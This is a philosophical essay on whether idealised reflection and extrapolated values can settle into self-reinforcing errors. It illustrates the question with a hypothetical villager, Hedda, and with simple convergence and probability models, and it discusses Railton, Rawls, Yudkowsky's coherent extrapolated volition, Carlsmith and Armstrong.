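# Failure modes of idealised reflection: can extrapolated values become trapped in self-reinforcing error?

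## What is idealised reflection, and what would it mean for it to get stuck?

Idealised reflection is a hypothetical process in which an agent revises its values with fuller information, more time and fewer biases than it has in ordinary life. Moral philosophers use the idea to explain how people can be wrong about what to value. For example, someone who has worked for years towards a career in medicine may discover that he only wanted to please his father, and may then say that medicine was never the right aim for him. The starting self is the agent with its present values. Extrapolated values are the values the agent would hold at the end of the process.

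Many theories give extrapolated values some authority over present ones. The boldest is idealising subjectivism, on which an agent should value whatever an idealised version of itself would value, because that version would value it. More cautious theories treat the outcome of reflection as good evidence about what to value, or as the best justification anyone is likely to get.

All of these theories depend on reflection improving on its starting point. But the agent must weigh evidence and arguments by some standard, and at first it has only its own. If those standards are bad in a particular way, a long and honest reflection might end in an error and leave the agent no way to notice it.

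### Three families of view

Ideal adviser theories appeal to a judge who is better placed than any real person. In the oldest modern version, the judge is a stranger. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) summarises this view as the claim that an act is morally right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it. Roderick Firth, who defended the view in 1952, made his observer omniscient about non-ethical facts and thought that any plausible description of it would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe quotes this phrase in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* as a sign that Firth had idealised too far.

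Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, replaced the stranger with an improved version of the person concerned, at least for questions about what is good for that person. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him feel worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete knowledge of his body and circumstances, unlimited imagination and faultless reasoning about means and ends. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear fluids if he were back in Lonnie's position. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want in that position because what he wants for himself may not show what is good for Lonnie. For instance, Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information, but Lonnie does. In similar accounts, Richard Brandt (*A Theory of the Good and the Right*, 1979) asked which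 desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, and Michael Smith (*The Moral Problem*, 1994) asked what a person would want if fully rational.

The method of reflective equilibrium starts from a person's own considered judgements rather than those of an imagined judge. Considered judgements are moral judgements that she makes calmly, with adequate information and no obvious source of distortion, such as a personal stake in the answer. She then looks for principles that account for them. Suppose she accepts the principle that one should always produce the greatest total happiness, and then thinks about a sheriff who could prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. She cannot keep both the principle and her conviction that framing him is wrong, but she may revise either. She reaches equilibrium when her judgements, principles and background theories all fit together.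 Nelson Goodman had described this mutual adjustment for rules of inference, and John Rawls named it and brought it into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Brandt objected that coherence among a person's opinions gives no reason to believe any of them.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, was a response to a different problem, which was what goal to give a very powerful artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that it act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but would not get him what he wants. Yudkowsky extends this from one missing fact to everything people would want if they knew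 more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He adds safeguards for cases in which the extrapolation becomes chaotic or strays too far from people as they are now.

Lonnie and Fred are easy cases because each lacks a fact and would change his mind as soon as he learned it. Idealisation is harder when the starting self's moral outlook itself needs correcting.

### Hedda's two reflections

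Suppose Hedda grew up in a valley where everyone teaches children that outsiders' pain counts for less. She is not cruel, but she would go to great trouble to spare a neighbour a broken leg and little trouble to spare an outsider the same injury, and she thinks this difference is right. Now suppose she reflects on this sincerely, for as long as she likes, looking up any fact she cares to.

In one course of events, Hedda begins with physiology. She had half believed that outsiders feel pain less sharply, and she learns that this is false. She is left with the claim that equal pains count unequally, and she looks for a principle that could support it. Birthplace seems a strange thing to matter so much. She also remembers passing an injured pedlar on the road, and a faint sense that she ought to have stopped. She has little confidence in that feeling but keeps it as something her principles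 might have to explain. Knight describes a similar case, in which a person with far-right commitments still feels some weak appeal in equality and liberty. A rule admitting only confident judgements would exclude these weaker ones, which principles might later have supported. Hedda then talks to outsiders, who point out things about her that she had missed. Marilyn Friedman, in a passage that appears in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, recommends dialogue for this reason, because a prejudice can be obvious to others while its owner cannot see it. By the end, Hedda no longer believes that outsiders' pain counts for less.

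In another course she starts from the same place and can look up the same facts. Again she gives up the false physiology. But this time she is stricter about method. Rawls suggested that a person could discard judgements she makes with hesitation, so the memory of the pedlar goes. He also wanted judgements from people who do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Hedda stretches this into a rule about testimony: outsiders would gain if everyone came to think their pain counted equally, so she gives little weight to what they tell her. (The valley people gain from the opposite conclusion, but nobody she trusts brings that up.)

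Then she finds arguments for her belief: parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, communities depend on reciprocity and outsiders have not contributed to hers, and people who try to care equally about everyone may end up caring about no one in particular. Each argument gives her some reason to help her neighbours first, but none shows that an outsider's broken leg is less bad than a neighbour's. Hedda doesn't notice that these are different conclusions, so she finishes with the belief she began with and a fairly sophisticated theory to defend it.

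Telling this second Hedda to be coherent would not help much, because she already is. Catherine Elgin's warning, which Knight reports, that the mutual support among a person's beliefs "may derive from a judicious disregard for contravening considerations" fits her well. Telling her to be impartial would not help either. Ben-Moshe, working from Adam Smith's impartial spectator, describes a society of slaveholders whose spectator weighs the interests of "all concerned" fairly but counts only slaveholders among those concerned. His remedy is to add a universal spectator who places no such limit on who counts. That is the right correction, but Hedda needs a reason to adopt it, and she already gives less weight to the people most likely to offer her one.

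Yudkowsky describes a similar-looking case in which reflection exposes the error. Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. Extrapolating Fred's growth exposes the rationalisation, because he already believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes one day to be free of it. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at the plan. The second Hedda has no hatred to diminish and no firm conviction that condemns the discount she applies to outsiders, so reflection has much less basis for correcting her.

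None of this shows that real people often reflect as the second Hedda does. Her story is a hypothetical case that makes the terms concrete.

### Fixed points, basins and traps

V stands for a person's values, including the standards by which she judges arguments, and R(V) stands for the values she would hold after one more round of reflection by those standards. A fixed point is a V for which R(V) = V, meaning that further reflection by those standards changes nothing. The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting values from which repeated reflection (V, R(V), R(R(V)) and so on) leads to it.

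An ancient method for finding the square root of 2 shows how the two ideas work together. The method starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, the guesses go to 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142, and settle on the positive root. Starting from −1, they go through the same numbers with a minus sign and settle on the negative root. The two roots are the procedure's fixed points, and each root's basin is the set of numbers with the same sign. Someone who needs the positive root but starts at −1 will never reach it by taking more steps, because each step brings the guess closer to the negative root.

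Reflection on values is messier than this. It may have no fixed point, and a person may drift or keep returning to the same views. It also takes in new material, such as books, conversations and accidents, and the order in which these arrive can matter. Reflection is path dependent when its end point depends on its order or accidents as well as on its inputs. For example, the outsiders' testimony moves Hedda if she hears it before she adopts her rule about interested parties, but barely affects her if she hears it afterwards. Rawls accepted that the course of reflection might affect where a person ends up, as Knight notes, and set the matter aside. The issue mattered more for Railton. One of his two suggestions for how there could be a definite fact about what Lonnie-Plus would want is to build him up through a series of small changes in Lonnie's beliefs. This works only if the order of the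 changes makes no difference to the result, and Railton himself calls that a big "if".

A trap is a mistaken fixed point whose own standards discount the evidence or arguments that would correct it. Each part of the definition is needed to distinguish traps from several more ordinary things that look like them.

Stability does not by itself make a trap. Hedda also thinks it wrong to hurt children for fun, and no amount of reflection changes her mind. That is a fixed point, and nobody should want it otherwise, since we hope correct values will be stable once reached. A tendency to resist correction does not by itself make a trap either, because correct values may even come with standards that discount opposing arguments. A decent person who hears a clever case for slavery will usually suspect the argument before she doubts her conviction.

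Plain error is another. Lonnie is wrong about the milk, but Railton describes how he might correct his mistake. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Still longing for something familiar, he buys a 7-Up, then several more, and wakes the next day much better. After enough trips, he reaches for clear drinks whenever he falls ill abroad, perhaps without ever knowing why. Lonnie slowly learns because he feels the effects of his mistake, whereas Hedda doesn't get that feedback because her mistake hurts other people.

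Railton thinks that societies sometimes do. When a social order discounts a group's interests, it creates a potential for unrest, which can force fuller recognition of that group. He acknowledges that this often fails. The group may be scattered, weak or repressed, or its members may have learned not to want what would be good for them. He points out that New World plantation slavery appeared late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. Even when the pressure does build, it comes from outside Hedda's reflection, and by her standards it counts as special pleading.

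Finding someone's carefully considered values repellent does not establish that their reflection went wrong, though people also tend to see a trap in such cases. Railton allows that some individuals may be so constituted that they need rather unappetising things to flourish. Where such ends are immoral or philistine, he would rather call them that than insist that they could never be part of anyone's good. An outsider's distaste is a reason to look again at how the person arrived at those values, and perhaps at the distaste as well.

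The second Hedda is trapped if her view is stable and mistaken, and the standards she now uses screen out what would correct it. The story establishes that her view is stable and that her standards screen out correction, but not that she is mistaken. The two main camps in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true, disagree on that point.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks about them. Moral anti-realists hold either that no moral claims are true or that their truth depends on somebody's attitudes. Both can say that the Nazis were really bad, as Sayre-McCord observes in *The Many Moral Realisms* (1986), and both can say that Hedda is wrong about outsiders. They disagree about what would make her wrong. For a realist, how much an outsider's pain matters does not depend on what Hedda concludes after reflection,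 and her conclusion is correct only if it matches that fact.

The three families do not correspond neatly to the two camps. Railton is a realist, and in his theory facts about Lonnie's body and situation make clear fluids good for him; Lonnie-Plus only identifies those facts. In an ideal observer theory like Firth's, the observer's approval makes the act right. Realists use reflective equilibrium, but so did Rawls, who was content to describe the method as a kind of psychology. Idealising subjectivism poses a problem for the idea of a trap, because it makes the end of Hedda's own ideal reflection the standard for what she should value. If her second course counts as ideal, then by that standard she has made no mistake and is not trapped.

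## If idealised reflection sets the standard, what could it get wrong?

Realists can agree with idealising subjectivists that Hedda should value whatever she would value after ideal reflection, since a very well-informed person might notice how much outsiders' pain matters. Subjectivists add that she should value it because she would value it after such reflection, which leaves no independent fact for her to notice. If the ideal Hedda's attitudes determine what is right for her, then asking whether those attitudes are mistaken seems like asking whether the rules of chess are wrong about how a bishop moves.

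But this argument rules out error only if the reflection really is ideal. The second Hedda, who kept her belief about outsiders, may have reflected sincerely and still made a mistake along the way. A subjectivist who wants to say this has to explain what can go wrong in a reflection without first deciding which conclusion is correct.

### What realists can say

For a realist, reflection is a way of finding out how much an outsider's pain matters, so it can fail. Hedda might know every physical fact and reason flawlessly, yet still get the answer wrong because she started from the wrong values.

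That makes her error easy to describe, but it doesn't help her find it. Sharon Street, an anti-realist philosopher, uses the comparison of a lottery. Many systems of values are coherent, including that of someone who cares only about counting blades of grass. If the truth about value had nothing to do with anyone's attitudes, Street argues, we would have little reason to think that our own system was the winning ticket. The comparison works only if each system has roughly the same chance of being true. We know the odds in a lottery because we know how it works, but nobody has shown that grass-counting is as likely to be right as kindness. A realist can therefore reject Street's odds, but Hedda can do the same to defend the values she learned in the valley.

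Hedda could also ask why an independent truth should matter to her. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), Loeb asks why anyone would care about their own good if it need have no connection with what moves them. The same worry arises about morality and is still debated. Timothy Williamson argued in *Good as Usual* (2025) that realism about value is easy to establish. In *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), Justin Clarke-Doane agrees, but thinks that many realists wanted something more. He quotes Allan Gibbard's remark that when we decide what to do, we have to think as if some property carried a "conclusive to-be-doneness". Hedda could grant that equal pains are equally bad and still wonder what that requires of her.

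Subjectivists avoid this problem by starting from what moves Hedda, but then they have to explain why her actual attitudes aren't enough. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) puts this challenge to anyone who bases values on people's responses but counts only the responses they would have in good conditions. Elsewhere, the reason for preferring good conditions is obvious. We ask the time of someone with an accurate watch because their answer depends on what time it is. A subjectivist can't say that the ideal Hedda's attitudes depend on what matters, because under subjectivism those attitudes determine what matters. Enoch concludes that the idealisation is either arbitrary or a sign that the subjectivist is tacitly relying on an independent truth.

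One reply compares values with colours. A ripe tomato looks brown under a green lamp, but we still call it red because it looks red to ordinary people in daylight. We can choose daylight as the standard without supposing that it reveals a redness independent of how things look. So idealising doesn't always presuppose an independent truth. But the comparison helps less with Hedda, because people broadly agree about daylight and disagree about whether her rule for discounting interested testimony belongs in good reflection.

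Enoch maintained his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, after a reply on the subjectivists' behalf. Dorsey thinks both sides have confused different jobs that idealisation can do. He argues that subjectivism itself requires some idealising of our attitudes, but not the kind most subjectivists use. Whoever is right, Enoch's question provides a useful test. A subjectivist who says that Hedda's reflection went wrong must identify a fault that doesn't depend on her conclusion being wrong.

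### Four errors a subjectivist can recognise

The clearest fault is a false factual belief that survives reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 essay on idealising subjectivism is discussed below, gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is a simple robot with no feelings, so taking it to the park does nothing that Alfred cares about, and he is making a mistake by his own standards.

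The second Hedda gave up her false physiology, but one of her arguments still relies on the claim that outsiders have contributed nothing to the valley. Suppose outsiders built the road that the valley uses to take its wool to market. They would have told her so, but she gives little weight to what they say. Her reflection then contains a factual error, and her rule about testimony keeps her from correcting it. A subjectivist can object to this error only if correcting it would change her conclusion. Hedda might learn about the road, drop that argument and reach the same conclusion from her other arguments.

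The outcome of reflection can also depend on accidents that the agent thinks shouldn't affect it. Suppose the second Hedda adopted her rule before hearing from outsiders only because a flood closed the road that month. If the road had been open, she would have listened to them first and come to think their pain counted equally. She may well say that the weather shouldn't decide how much a person's suffering matters. If so, she has a reason of her own to distrust her conclusion.

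Hedda would have to disown the flood's influence on her values, however, and she may not. She could consider it lucky, like being vaccinated the week before an epidemic. That an accident shaped her values isn't enough reason to disown its influence, because accidents shape everyone's values. People who love their home town would have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and few of them think this is a reason to stop loving their own. Even if Hedda does disown the flood's influence, both of her possible conclusions depend on whether the flood happened, so she still has to choose between them.

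The most fitting criticism of her is that she departed from her own standards of reflection. She applied her rule about interested parties to the outsiders but not to her neighbours, and she treated arguments for helping neighbours first as proof that outsiders' injuries are less bad. We can see these faults without knowing how much outsiders' pain matters, and they would be just as bad in someone arguing for equality.

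Still, correcting them may not change her mind. If Hedda applies her rule evenly, she discounts her neighbours as well as the outsiders, so she has little testimony to go on and keeps the belief she started with. She might also have had a worse rule, such as always trusting the valley's elders about outsiders, which she could follow faithfully for ever.

Finally, reflection may end in values that the starting self would reject with good reason. In one of Carlsmith's cases, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that reading it would make him an egoist too, and that he would then think the book had helped him see the truth. He now has some reason not to read it, whatever his later self would think.

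This test gives an awkward result for Hedda, because her starting self may reject the reflection that we think went well. Before reflecting, she thinks it right that outsiders' pain counts for less. If someone showed her both possible futures, she would probably recognise herself in the second Hedda and be dismayed by the first, who gave up everything the valley taught her. She may have good reason to reject the first future by her present standards. To say that her reason isn't good by better standards, we need to know which standards are better.

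The test does catch some bad endings. Suppose the second Hedda extends her theory and decides that in a dry year the valley may divert the river and leave the outsiders thirsty. The starting Hedda, who is not cruel, would be horrified. She firmly believes it is wrong, and the theory that overrode this conviction rests on a confusion she could come to see.

A thoroughgoing anti-realist thinks that no standards for valuing, or for reflecting on values, hold independently of anyone's attitudes. He can still accept that the first three errors are errors. False beliefs about roads are false whatever anyone thinks of morality, though he may add that they matter only if Hedda cares about the truth or about something that depends on it. In the other two cases, Hedda herself supplies the standard, by disowning the accident or by adopting the rule she breaks. He can accept the fourth only if "good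 reason" means a reason by the starting Hedda's own standards, and even then he will ask why her judgement should override the later Hedda's.

### Which reflection is the ideal one?

All of this assumes that there is a definite ideal Hedda to compare with the actual one. The ideal Hedda is usually defined as Hedda with full information. Rosati (1995) calls views of this kind about a person's own good, including Railton's and Brandt's, "Ideal Advisor" accounts. She explains that they appeal partly because they seem to offer a way to compare very different lives, since an adviser who knew what each was like could say which he would prefer.

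Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that no adviser could know what each of a person's possible lives is like and compare them. A written report of a life leaves out what it is like to live it. If the adviser instead lives each life in turn, what he already knows will distort his experience of some of them. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish woman who has no idea what other lives are open to her. Nobody can experience her life as she does while remembering several others. We might wipe the adviser's memory before each life and restore all his memories at the end, but then his preferences may reflect how he copes with the shock of getting them back.

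Sobel's deeper objection, quoted in Murphy (1999), is that the limits we idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Rosati has a related worry about the idealised adviser's authority. What a person learns from an experience depends on her character, and an adviser who had lived every life from the inside might no longer share that person's character. Murphy responded by dropping idealised information altogether and basing a person's welfare on what she actually desires.

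These arguments concern a person's own good, but the same difficulty applies to Hedda's values. The information she most lacks is what it is like to lie by the road with a broken leg while valley people walk past. To know that fully, she would have to know what it is like to be an outsider, without her trust in the valley or her sense of belonging there. Someone who had been through that might well care equally about everyone. But Hedda could ask why she should defer to this person, who seems to be a version of her with what she valued taken away. A stronger idealisation can correct more errors, but it also gives her less reason to regard the resulting values as her own.

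In his essay, Carlsmith, who had treated idealising subjectivism as something like his best guess about ethics, takes this problem further by looking for a way to pick out the right idealisation. He imagines a robot whose only goal, to make paperclips, is written down in a particular part of its machinery. The task would be easy for this robot, because engineers could make it cleverer and check that the goal was still there. People's values aren't written down in one place like this. Their desires, habits and second thoughts are tangled together, and the idealisation is supposed to settle what their values are, so nobody can test it by checking whether it preserved them.

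One option is to describe the procedure without mentioning the person's attitudes, and full information is again the best candidate. Carlsmith thinks a being with anything close to full information would be very strange. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. This being tells him that the light is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather make a world of happy puppies. The being says that would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith can't tell whether it sees something precious or has turned into an alien.

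Even a person who eventually learns everything might also reach different values depending on the path her reflection takes. And facts alone don't settle conflicts among her values. Carlsmith's argument suggests that if Hedda can't work out how much to care about outsiders from what she knows now about the world, she won't be able to work it out by learning everything else. Reflective equilibrium has the same gap, because someone must decide how much weight to give simple principles against particular judgements. Scientists can favour simplicity because it has helped them find the truth, but a subjectivist can't give that reason until he has a truth about value that simplicity could help him find.

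Another option is to let the person's actual attitudes determine the procedure, so that Hedda should reflect in whatever way she now endorses. But she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about outsiders. This option also gives her views about method a power over her other values that they may not deserve. If she favours consistency, for example, it isn't clear why that preference should eliminate her concern for the pedlar rather than count as one concern among many. Worst of all, this option makes her choice of method infallible. If she now wants to trust the elders on everything, the theory gives her no grounds to criticise that wish. In practice, people do criticise their methods, often because they don't like where the methods lead.

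The remaining option is to use the procedure she would choose after being idealised, but this is circular, because we need to know how to idealise her before we can find out what she would choose. We might settle for a procedure that she would approve of after undergoing it, but Carlsmith replies that "self-ratification is too cheap." The second Hedda approves of her reflection, and someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing too, since he would believe it had shown him their value.

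If we mix actual and idealised attitudes, it is hard to know where to stop. Suppose ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and ten more copies spend another thousand years checking each step. Carlsmith asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or another layer to check the checkers. Real people stop because they run out of time, but a theory that defines value by a fully ideal process needs a better reason for stopping, and Carlsmith can't find one.

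Carlsmith considers two ways the problem might be manageable. Most sensible procedures might end in much the same place, or they might disagree about many things but still agree on enough to be useful. For example, almost no plausible idealised version of Carlsmith wants to eat as many bricks as possible, so it would be a mistake for him to spend his life eating bricks. This seems right, and it shows that some choices can still be mistakes even if the ideal self is vaguely defined. It helps Hedda less, because the two reflections we have imagined for her disagree about the question she wants to answer.

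One argument for betting on convergence anyway is that Hedda gains by deferring to good procedures if they all agree, and loses nothing if they don't, because then no answer was better than any other. A reader of the essay objected that the bet is safe only for people whose values are still unformed. Someone with firm convictions could give up something she cares about for the arbitrary result of a process she barely understands. I'd expect Hedda, before any reflection, to say this about her loyalty to the valley, and a committed opponent of slavery could say it with equal force.

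Carlsmith's last objection is that the view makes people too passive. On a simple version, a thing is good if I would believe it good given full information. Someone who already has full information and wonders whether pleasure is good must then check whether she believes it is, but she was relying on the theory to decide what to believe. Carlsmith notes that other versions avoid this loop, for instance by appealing to desires, which can arise without a decision. He thinks the example still shows that people must at some point make up their own minds, which the view tends to hide.

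Carlsmith concludes that no single idealisation has a privileged claim to define a person's values. The people she might become can advise her, and she may trust some of them a great deal, but she has to decide how far to follow them. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow him. In the same way, the starting Hedda isn't bound by the conclusions of either the first or the second Hedda. When she chooses between them, she will use the values she acquired in the valley.

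### When a trap is only a value we dislike

In an extreme example, Gibbard imagines a coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula has no false beliefs, no conflicting desires and no standards that he fails to meet, so none of the four errors applies to him. If his values come from his own ideal reflection, he seems to have every reason to torture people.

Street accepts this. In her view a person's reasons are, in words that Walden quotes, "a function of his or her particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points", so someone who doesn't care about the suffering of others, and can remain indifferent coherently and with full self-awareness, has no reason to relieve it. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard disagree. They think some moral commitments follow from having any point of view on what to do, so Caligula must be making a mistake. If they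 are right, a subjectivist could fault him without appealing to realism, but would have to show which of Caligula's own commitments he has violated.

Street's defence of her view in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) relies on describing such people carefully. The title refers to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight pain on a Wednesday. Street points out that if his preferences change at midnight, the man of Monday arranges for the man of Tuesday to suffer against his will, which is much stranger than one person having an odd taste. Richard Chappell replied in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Street leaves out another interpretation of the example. The disagreement matters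 here because some people who sound coherent in a one-line description turn out to have conflicts when we fill in the details, and a conflict gives reflection something to resolve.

We can also imagine a Hedda with no such conflicts. She knows who built the road. She applies her rule about interested parties as strictly to her neighbours as to outsiders, she never confuses helping neighbours first with thinking their injuries worse, and she felt nothing when she passed the pedlar. She just cares less about outsiders' pain. A thoroughgoing anti-realist will say that this Hedda has made no mistake and that people who call her trapped are only expressing dislike of her values. He can share that dislike, argue with her and protect outsiders from her. He can even say, on the basis of his own values, that she ought to change, but he can't say that her reflection failed.

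If anti-realism is true, this account of her seems correct. It is also a reason to be careful about calling a reflection trapped because of where it ended. Realists will think it leaves out the most important fact about her, which is that she is wrong about the outsiders. Nothing in her reflection can settle this dispute between realists and anti-realists.

The reply doesn't excuse the second Hedda, who fell short of her own standards. She also remembered the pedlar and felt faintly that she should have stopped. An anti-realist can count that feeling as one of her values and ask whether she had any good reason to discard it.

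## How can a process of reflection settle on an error and stay there?

The second Hedda stopped reflecting because she saw no reason to continue. If V(n) is her values after n rounds of reflection, then V(n+1) = R(V(n)), where R is a round of revision by her current standards. Her values include those standards, so when her values change, the way she chooses the next change does too. By contrast, a method that finds the square root of 2 by improving successive guesses uses the same rule however bad the current guess is.

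When a person gives more weight to opinions close to her own, where her reflection ends can depend on where it starts. Suppose Hedda is considering how much outsiders' pain counts, and let c be her current view, where 0 means not at all and 1 means as much as a neighbour's. Outsiders tell her the right figure is 1, her neighbours tell her it is 0, and in each round she adopts a weighted average of the two. If she always gives both groups equal weight, she moves to 0.5 wherever she started. But if she trusts people more when their opinion is close to hers, weighting outsiders by c² and neighbours by (1 − c)², then from 0.4 she moves to 0.31, 0.16, 0.04 and then almost to 0, while from 0.6 she moves to 0.69, 0.84, 0.96 and then almost to 1.

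Once c is near 0, she gives outsiders' testimony almost no weight, so hearing more of it makes almost no difference. If outsiders' pain counts as much as anyone's, then 1 is the right answer and 0 is a trap, but she reaches either one by the same method and with the same growing confidence. Starting below 0.5 is enough to lead her to the wrong answer, even if nobody deceives her.

### Stopping when nothing seems wrong

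In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015), Stuart Armstrong argues that reflective equilibrium and several plans for controlling AI share a weakness. A person seeking reflective equilibrium stops when her morality is consistent and she no longer wants to change it or the rules by which she revises it. This test covers only the morality she has at that moment. She started from her original intuitions and hopes they have led somewhere good, but she doesn't check the result against them. If the process has gone badly, the result will still pass the test. Armstrong says the same of CEV: a nasty extrapolated volition would be coherent and include no desire to extrapolate further.

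Yudkowsky himself puts little trust in consistency. In *My Kind of Reflection*, he points out that five accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but so will a map drawn from imagination and four copies of it. He expects someone who keeps improving her map to make it consistent as a side effect. But if she takes consistency as a sign that she has finished, she may stop with a map that is still wrong.

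Any long reflection will contain mistakes, because people get tired, confuse concepts and reason badly. Armstrong thinks these mistakes are more likely to end the process too early than to cancel out, as small measurement errors often do. If a mistake leaves the agent's values in conflict, the agent keeps reflecting and may correct it, but if it happens to make the values consistent, the reflection ends and the mistake remains.

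Armstrong's example is someone who wants to preserve human cultures and also wants individuals to be free. Suppose she is thinking about a religious community that takes its daughters out of school at twelve. As long as she cares about both, she has to work out what the community may ask of its members, what the girls would need in order to leave, and much else. If she stops caring about cultures, she can answer at once, and the relief may feel like insight. She is unlikely to regain the lost value, because she no longer counts the losses that would once have troubled her as reasons to reconsider. He adds that a person could also become so attached to some imagined future that she overrides her objections to it, with the same result.

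One commenter on the essay replied that consistency doesn't require deleting values. On his view, a person who reflects well finds new ways of describing her old values that still fit the cases she cared about, and deleting a value leaves her inconsistent with the morality she began with. That seems right about good reflection, but it assumes that she keeps comparing her new morality with the old one, and Armstrong says this check is missing. Armstrong answered that the challenge is to define which changes are legitimate.

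Many Westerners no longer value honouring their ancestors. The same commenter thought the value had faded because it was demanding to maintain, while another thought people had stopped believing that the dead exist to be honoured. If the second explanation is correct, nothing has gone wrong, just as Alfred makes no mistake when he learns that his puppy is a robot and stops taking it to the park. So whether dropping a value is a mistake depends on why the person dropped it.

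A blanket ban on simplification would be too crude for the same reason. Another reader suggested that resolving a conflict should never make a morality less complex, and Armstrong had proposed something similar. This rule would stop people from solving a hard problem by ignoring half of it. But it would also stop the first Hedda from giving up the distinction between neighbours and outsiders, because doing so makes her morality simpler.

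Armstrong's *Integral vs differential ethics, continued* (2015) suggests letting judgements about the whole result override judgements about each step. In an example from population ethics, adding happy people to the world seems acceptable, and so does sharing happiness more equally, but a long series of such steps leads to the claim that we could improve the world by creating trillions of people in agony, provided we also created enough happy people. Someone can reject that conclusion and infer that one of the steps must be wrong, even if she can't find a fault in any of them. A commenter objected that a clash between the steps and the conclusion shows only that there is an error somewhere. Armstrong replied that, where values are concerned, the person has to choose which to give up. Under his suggestion, reflection is no longer judged purely by its own consistency. But how much this helps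 depends on the overall judgement, and the starting Hedda's overall judgement is that outsiders' pain counts for less.

### How much does a way back matter?

We can model the conflict between cultures and freedom with invented numbers. Suppose that in each round the agent has a 5% chance of reconciling the two values and a 1% chance of wrongly dropping one of them. Otherwise it carries on as before. It stops once it has reconciled them. This model is much cruder than the computer simulations of reflective equilibrium that philosophers have built, but it separates two things that are easy to confuse.

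If dropping a value is permanent, the reflection ends as soon as either event happens. The chance that it ends in error is 0.01/(0.05 + 0.01), or one in six. An agent with ten separate conflicts of this kind would have only a 16% chance of resolving them all without losing a value.

Now suppose that in each later round the agent has a 0.002 chance of recovering the dropped value, which returns it to the original conflict. It will always reconcile the values eventually, though it may take a long time. A dropped value stays missing for 1/0.002 = 500 rounds on average. If T is the expected number of rounds from the start to reconciliation, then

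T = 1 + 0.94T + 0.01(500 + T),

because the agent always uses one round, then has a 0.94 chance of being where it was and a 0.01 chance of losing a value and having to get it back. Solving this gives T = 120. With no errors at all, the expected time would be 1/0.05 = 20 rounds. The other hundred rounds are time that the agent can expect to spend with a value missing.

More generally, if s is the chance of reconciling the values, e the chance of dropping one and x the chance of recovering it, then T = (1 + e/x)/s. Only the ratio of e to x matters for the delay, so making errors ten times rarer saves exactly as much time as making recovery ten times more likely:

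| Chance of dropping a value | Chance of recovering it | Chance of ending in error | Expected rounds to reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (not needed) | 0 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 in 6 | may never happen |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 | 120 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 30 |

Whether an agent gets trapped therefore depends on both its chance of going wrong, e, and its chance of getting out, x. A careless agent that can always reopen a question may do better in the long run than a careful one that can't. Of the remedies Armstrong lists, preventing errors lowers e, while learning to recognise the signs of a bad end point might raise x. Keeping a second copy of the agent for comparison, as one commenter suggested, would also raise x, provided the copy hadn't made the same mistake.

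Even an agent that can eventually recover from error may take many rounds of reflection to do so. After 100 rounds, an agent with a 0.002 chance of recovery per round has a 14% chance of being in error, compared with 17% for an agent that cannot recover. After 1,000 rounds, the figures are 3% and 17%. A theory that appeals to unlimited reflection can rely on the long run, but a person may gain very little from the possibility of recovery if it would take several lifetimes.

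### Self-supporting standards

In the model, the chance of recovery is given, but an agent's own standards can lower it. Yudkowsky (2008) describes an extreme case in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* and introduces it with an urn. Someone draws nine balls, three red and six white. If she assumes that every draw has the same chance of being red, and that the urn's maker picked this chance at random, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If she assumes that the urn began with ten balls of each colour and that nobody puts balls back, the probability is 7/11, because seven of the eleven remaining balls are red. So drawing white balls can make red either less or more likely, depending on what she assumed beforehand.

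Yudkowsky then imagines beings who treat the whole world like the second urn and expect past regularities to fail. The sun has risen every day of their lives, so they expect it not to rise tomorrow, and it rises. They keep the rule, though we would take this as a reason to give it up. Asked why they keep a way of thinking that never works, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" They are using the rule to assess its own record, and by that rule a long run of failures suggests that success is coming.

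These beings are worse off than someone who ignores evidence, because each failure makes them more confident. The second Hedda, who already discounts what outsiders tell her, could end up like them if she also takes stronger protests as a sign that the outsiders have more to gain. She will then trust them less the harder they try to persuade her.

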